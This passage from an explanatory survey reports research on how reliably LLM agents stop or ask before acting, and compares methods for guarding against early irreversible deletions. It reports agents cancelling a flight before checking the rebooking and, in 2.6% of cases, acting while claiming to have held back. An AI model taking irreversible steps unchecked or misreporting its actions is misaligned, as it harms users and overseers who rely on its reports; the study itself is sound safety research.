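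### How often agents stop when they should

An agent can also stop and ask the user, which requires no undo tool. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably 17 models do this, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing tool or conflicting evidence, and the agent should refuse it or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore gets no pair right.

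On average, the models handled 80.6% of the first kind correctly and 59.1% of the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on whole pairs, at 59.5%. Models were about as likely to stop when the task would only produce a report as when it would change data. However, *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found that agents acted more often when they could undo the action, so agents may take reversibility into account in some settings.

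In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent should confirm that a suitable seat exists before cancelling, but several models cancelled first and then reported that the rebooking was impossible. Ease is one possible explanation, since cancelling may take less work than finding a replacement. But the request mentions the cancellation first, so the models may have followed that order.

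Among tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool's output had already shown the agent the reason to stop, so more information alone would not have prevented them. In 2.6% of the runs where stopping was correct, the agent acted but claimed to have held back, which could leave a user unaware of a change that needs attention.

### What each method does about an early deletion

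Suppose an agent has copied some data and now proposes to delete the original, with no backup and no check of the copy. The methods would affect the order differently:

| Method | What happens to the deletion | Does it correct the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying irreversible steps | It moves behind the other planned steps | Yes, if the plan includes the checks |
| BLACKSWAN | It waits while the agent looks for faults | Yes, if the agent suspects the copy and can test it |
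| Static command checks | It runs, because the command is valid | No |
| SagaLLM's compensating actions | It runs, and recovery needs a good copy | No, they only limit the damage |
| POLAR | It stops if POLAR finds no way to restore the data | Only if the agent then makes a backup and tries again |
| Asking the user | It waits for an answer | Yes, if the user knows what is missing |

Delaying the deletion and looking for faults work well together. The delay protects against a dependency the agent has overlooked, and looking for faults can add a check that the plan left out. The agent still has to make backups before it deletes anything, in case both fail.
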